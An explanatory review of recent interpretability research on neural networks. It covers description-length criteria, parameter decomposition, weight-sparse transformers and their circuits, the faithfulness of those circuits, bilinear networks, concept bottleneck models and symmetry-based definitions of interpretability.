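Only the first kind of complexity is easy to count. Suppose the two intermediate values in our rank-2 layer are a loan applicant's income and debt. We could replace them with income plus debt and income minus debt, and adjust $B$ to compensate. The layer would still compute the same function from 400 numbers, but its intermediate values would be harder to interpret. Infinitely many other pairs would also work, and we can't choose between them by counting numbers. An attention head's queries and keys can be rewritten in the same way.

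The proposed solution is to choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret. If the code never ranks two models differently from how hard people find them to interpret, every compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion. This is because when $M'$ has a shorter description than $M$, it is also no harder to interpret, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or less while the left-hand side is zero or more.

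The guarantee is sound, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption. To check whether a code has this property, we would need to know how hard people find different models to understand, which is what the team hoped to avoid measuring. They point out that the code in their own worked example doesn't have it. They suggest codes that favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical models, and justify this by explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of what successful networks learn.

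They add that their results don't depend on the conjecture, because a suitable code can't compress a model that has no simpler interpretation. But that is true only of a code that already tracks interpretability, since an ordinary code could still compress the model into parts that nobody understands.

A rewrite can also be shorter because it computes the same output by different steps. Strict refinement replaces each box with a diagram that computes the same function, so the values passed between the original boxes are preserved. In practice, researchers often require only that the whole model's output stay about the same. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example of how this can go wrong, using a toy model whose logic the researchers already knew. Transcoders of the type used in attribution graphs could turn a chain of several steps into a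 sum of single steps, so the outputs matched but the chain no longer appeared in the result.

### Splitting the weights

The matrices of a trained network rarely have rank 2, but on any one input a network may use only a small part of each matrix. *Parameter decomposition* looks for those parts. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out. Each piece measures how much of the direction $v_c$ the input $x$ contains and writes that amount along $u_c$, since $(u_c v_c^{\top})x = (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

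The first version of the method stored every piece as a full copy of the network's weights, which took too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the rank-one pieces. Its method also trains a separate function to estimate which pieces matter on each input, so researchers no longer have to set the number of those pieces in advance.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the method to a complete small language model. They want as few pieces as possible to matter on any input, and to be able to switch off the rest *in any combination* without changing the output. If one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as important.

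The strict version of the test rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Suppose we invented a separate piece for every training text, each of which reproduced the model's output on that text alone. Using one piece at a time would give perfect outputs but reveal nothing about the model. This decomposition fails the test because switching on pieces made for other texts would ruin the output. The same requirement should also let researchers combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of wider behaviour, since the pieces needed for one text won't disrupt the output on another.

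There are too many combinations to try all of them, so during training a program searches for the ones that do the most damage. This is the main change from the 2025 version, which chose combinations at random.

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. The team split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 are in use and an average of 205 matter at each position in a text. When they allowed the method up to eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders kept dividing their features into narrower ones.

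Many of the pieces are easy to describe, although they come without labels. For example, one piece of a key matrix is active on the word "it", and one piece of a query matrix is active on verbs such as "is". Together they detect phrases like "it is". Most pieces in the attention layers are spread over several heads, including a pair that makes heads attend to recent tokens. This helps explain why it is hard to assign a function to a whole head.

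If all the pieces are on and only $\Delta$ is missing, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the pieces that matter, it rises to 2.94, a loss that the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

The decomposition also fails its own strict test if the search for harmful combinations runs long enough. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces completely change what the model predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an attacker can add up harmless noise from many unused parts, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

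As a practical test, the team edited one piece of the model by hand so that it would complete emoticons with the letter "o". This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had more side effects than the manual edit across the whole dataset. The team says it picked a favourable case.

They also point out that the method looks for a short description of the weights a model uses on an input, whereas people want to understand the computation. The computation may not have a short description, because a few simple pieces can still interact in complicated ways when they pass through the MLP neurons. In terms of the parsimony criterion, even the representation complexity is only an approximation here.

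The newest version, from September 2026, is meant to make the pieces easier to label. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai pair each piece with a feature of the kind that sparse autoencoders find, and the piece is on only when its feature is active. They also train the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from instead of the model's final output. To test the pieces, they gave a language model four passages that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

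| Model | Matrix | New method | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | MLP input, layer 0 | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP output, layer 13 | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | attention output, layer 17 | 57% | 22% |

In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature had 6.7 times as much effect on that feature, relative to other features, as removing random pieces. For the older method the ratio was 0.9, so removing its pieces was no more targeted than removing random ones.

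But these results for the two larger models cover one matrix each, and Cao and colleagues have decomposed every layer only in GPT-2 Small. They also left out the requirement that unimportant pieces can be switched off in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to read, but there is less reason to expect that explanations of single inputs will add up to an explanation of the whole model.

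### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make transformers easier to interpret by training them with most of their weights set to zero. They trained the models on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and shrank during training, down to about one weight in 1,000 for the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

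A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but those features can still be densely connected. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that setting weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure that there are few connections. Gao regards having to train a new model as a drawback of this approach, not its purpose.

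To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could reach a target loss with every other node fixed at its average value. The usual target was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss on Python code.

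The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to follow completely:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
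3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier text, and the model treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in ten tokens but only 0.02 in 100, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. It does, even when the whole network is running, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Intermediate values from a short example wouldn't have led anyone to expect this failure.

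Sparse training gives a model structure, but people still had to work out what the nodes mean, which took about a day for each circuit. Some nodes also serve other functions on other texts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

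Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

They therefore want to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Without a bridge, an explanation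 of a sparse model applies only to that model.

### Is the small circuit the real one?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was less consistent. Drori then tested whether those circuits show what the full model does.

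In one task, the model has to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori made the task nonsensical by changing the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about ten for the original task. No one had trained the model on the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the circuit by choosing which nodes to delete.

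Other circuits did the task correctly, but not in the way the full model does it. For example, one head that attends from the end of the sentence to the name in the full model attends equally to every token in the circuit. It gets the right answer only because the remaining values are close to zero everywhere except at the name. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit than in the full model.

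Another test used sentences with two names, where the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. On those sentences, a circuit can get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. These circuits evidently chose the opposite of the second name's gender, although the full model must have been doing something closer to matching the first.

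Drori blames the method used to search for circuits, not sparse training. Most of these experiments also set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is better supported, because it correctly predicted how the complete model would fail. Drori's result is still a reason for caution about description length, because a search that rewards only small size and correct answers can find an explanation that is short, readable and wrong.

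### Layers made of products

Other researchers change the functions inside a network. In an ordinary MLP, a non-linear function such as ReLU stands between the matrices, so we can't multiply two layers together. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) replace it with multiplication. Each layer of their *χ-net* calculates two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them entry by entry:

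$$f(x) = (Ax) \odot (Bx).$$

This is a *bilinear* layer. Every output is a sum of terms like $x_1x_2$ or $x_3^2$, and adding a constant 1 to the input also allows linear and constant terms. A network with three such layers is a polynomial of degree at most eight. We can also unfold it into a *tensor network*, a diagram of linear maps that takes several copies of the input, and apply linear algebra to the whole network.

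One of these tools splits an interaction into separate patterns. For example,

$$2x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The output rises when the two inputs have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. In an image-classifying network, each such pattern is an image that people can look at.

The team trained a three-layer χ-net to recognise digits in photographs. It was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network, and the gap was between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points at every depth from one to four layers. They then used an algorithm that rearranges the coordinates between layers by their importance to the whole network and removes the least important. It could remove about 70% of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy.

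This is close to an automatic version of our rank-2 example. The algorithm provably keeps the relative difference between the unfolded networks within a tolerance we choose in advance, though the proof doesn't yet bound the effect on accuracy. It also replaces the arbitrary choice of coordinates with a principled one, but the coordinates that matter most to the calculation aren't necessarily the ones that mean something to people.

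In this case, many of the first layer's patterns looked like something familiar, such as edges or rough digits. The next two layers mostly added patterns together instead of multiplying them, so the team could trace each answer back to the image, and the results looked like recognisable digits. People looked at these pictures, which came from the weights, and labelled them.

It is less clear what would happen in a language model, whose internal directions can't be viewed as pictures. Dooms and colleagues cite earlier work which found that transformers with bilinear layers are about 6% less sample-efficient, and so need slightly more training data. They also expect interactions across many layers in deeper networks to be harder to interpret.

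### Models that come with labels

Some designs fix the meaning of certain parts before training. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the first stage predicts concepts people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and the second uses only those concepts to name the species. If the second stage is a short list of rules, we can give a rewrite explanation that leads from the concepts to the answer. But the first stage is usually a neural network, and the concept labels don't explain how it gets from pixels to "black wings".

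DisCoCirc models take their labels from the grammar of a text, so a box is labeled "follows" or "hired" before training starts. These labels are only abstract, because the numbers on the wires have no meanings of their own. The labels also don't guarantee that the parts will learn the intended rules, since one DisCoCirc model learned to answer a more general question than the one its designers had in mind.

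A third option is to train a transformer that people can read as a program. Gao and colleagues mention *Learning transformer programs* by Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in which the learned circuits resemble code in RASP, a programming language designed around a transformer's operations. We can work out what every part of such a program does, but the code gives a meaning to only some of its variables. A rule such as "copy the token that came after the last comma" has a clear meaning because it refers only to tokens and positions. If a variable instead holds a learned number from 0 to 9, we can follow every line that uses it and still not know what a 7 stands for.

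Designers have also begun to build larger language models to be interpretable. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) draws the main components of one such model, Steerling-8B, in a notation that translates directly into 33 lines of code. The notation makes it easier to see how information flows through a model, for instance where features stay separate and where they mix. Like the diagrams of Tull and colleagues, it specifies the calculation exactly but doesn't show that the labels are right.

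### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Concept bottlenecks are close to what Barbiero and other colleagues think all interpretable models should look like. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that existing definitions, including that of Tull and colleagues, give no formal way to check whether a model is interpretable and no principles for designing one. They propose four conditions, each of which requires something to stay the same when we translate or simplify the model:

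- *Inference equivariance.* A person can predict the model's output. Translating an input into the person's own terms and then predicting must give the same result as running the model and then translating its output.
- *Information invariance.* We can replace the input with a much smaller summary and lose nothing that matters for the task.
- *Concept-closure invariance.* The model's concepts apply to the same things as the person's. We may translate "black" as "noir", which picks out the same objects, but not as "un".
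- *Structural invariance.* The model belongs to a class of functions that the person can reason about. Someone who can think only in weighted sums can't follow a model that computes "exclusive or", but someone who can handle a bend in a line might.

The second condition makes the first one practical to test. There are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, about $10^{30}$, so nobody could check them all. If the model first reduces the image to five yes-or-no concepts, there are only 32 cases to check.

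A model is interpretable to a particular person only if it meets all four conditions. These conditions exclude a decision tree whose rules refer to single pixels. Tull and colleagues' definition might accept that tree, because a pixel's brightness has a concrete meaning. The conditions also exclude sparse autoencoders, on the grounds that the functions these autoencoders allow have no well-defined structure. Barbiero and colleagues think mechanistic interpretability in general pays too little attention to whether its concepts match people's and to removing irrelevant information.

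Gauderis and colleagues reply that the four symmetries are a natural guide for designing new models but are hard to apply to an already trained network, which may not have them. They argue that their own two principles, compositionality and short description, lead to similar requirements. For example, rewriting a model to make it shorter removes irrelevant information. Description length also lets us compare how interpretable two versions of a model are, even when neither is fully interpretable.

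This last advantage matters for the networks people use, which would fail a test that required all four conditions. But it is smaller than it sounds, because Barbiero and colleagues also want to measure how far a model meets each condition. The disagreement is mostly about whether to start from the person or from the model. Either way, what a particular person can understand is the hardest quantity to determine. Barbiero and colleagues take the person's ways of reasoning as given, while Gauderis and colleagues build them into the choice of code.
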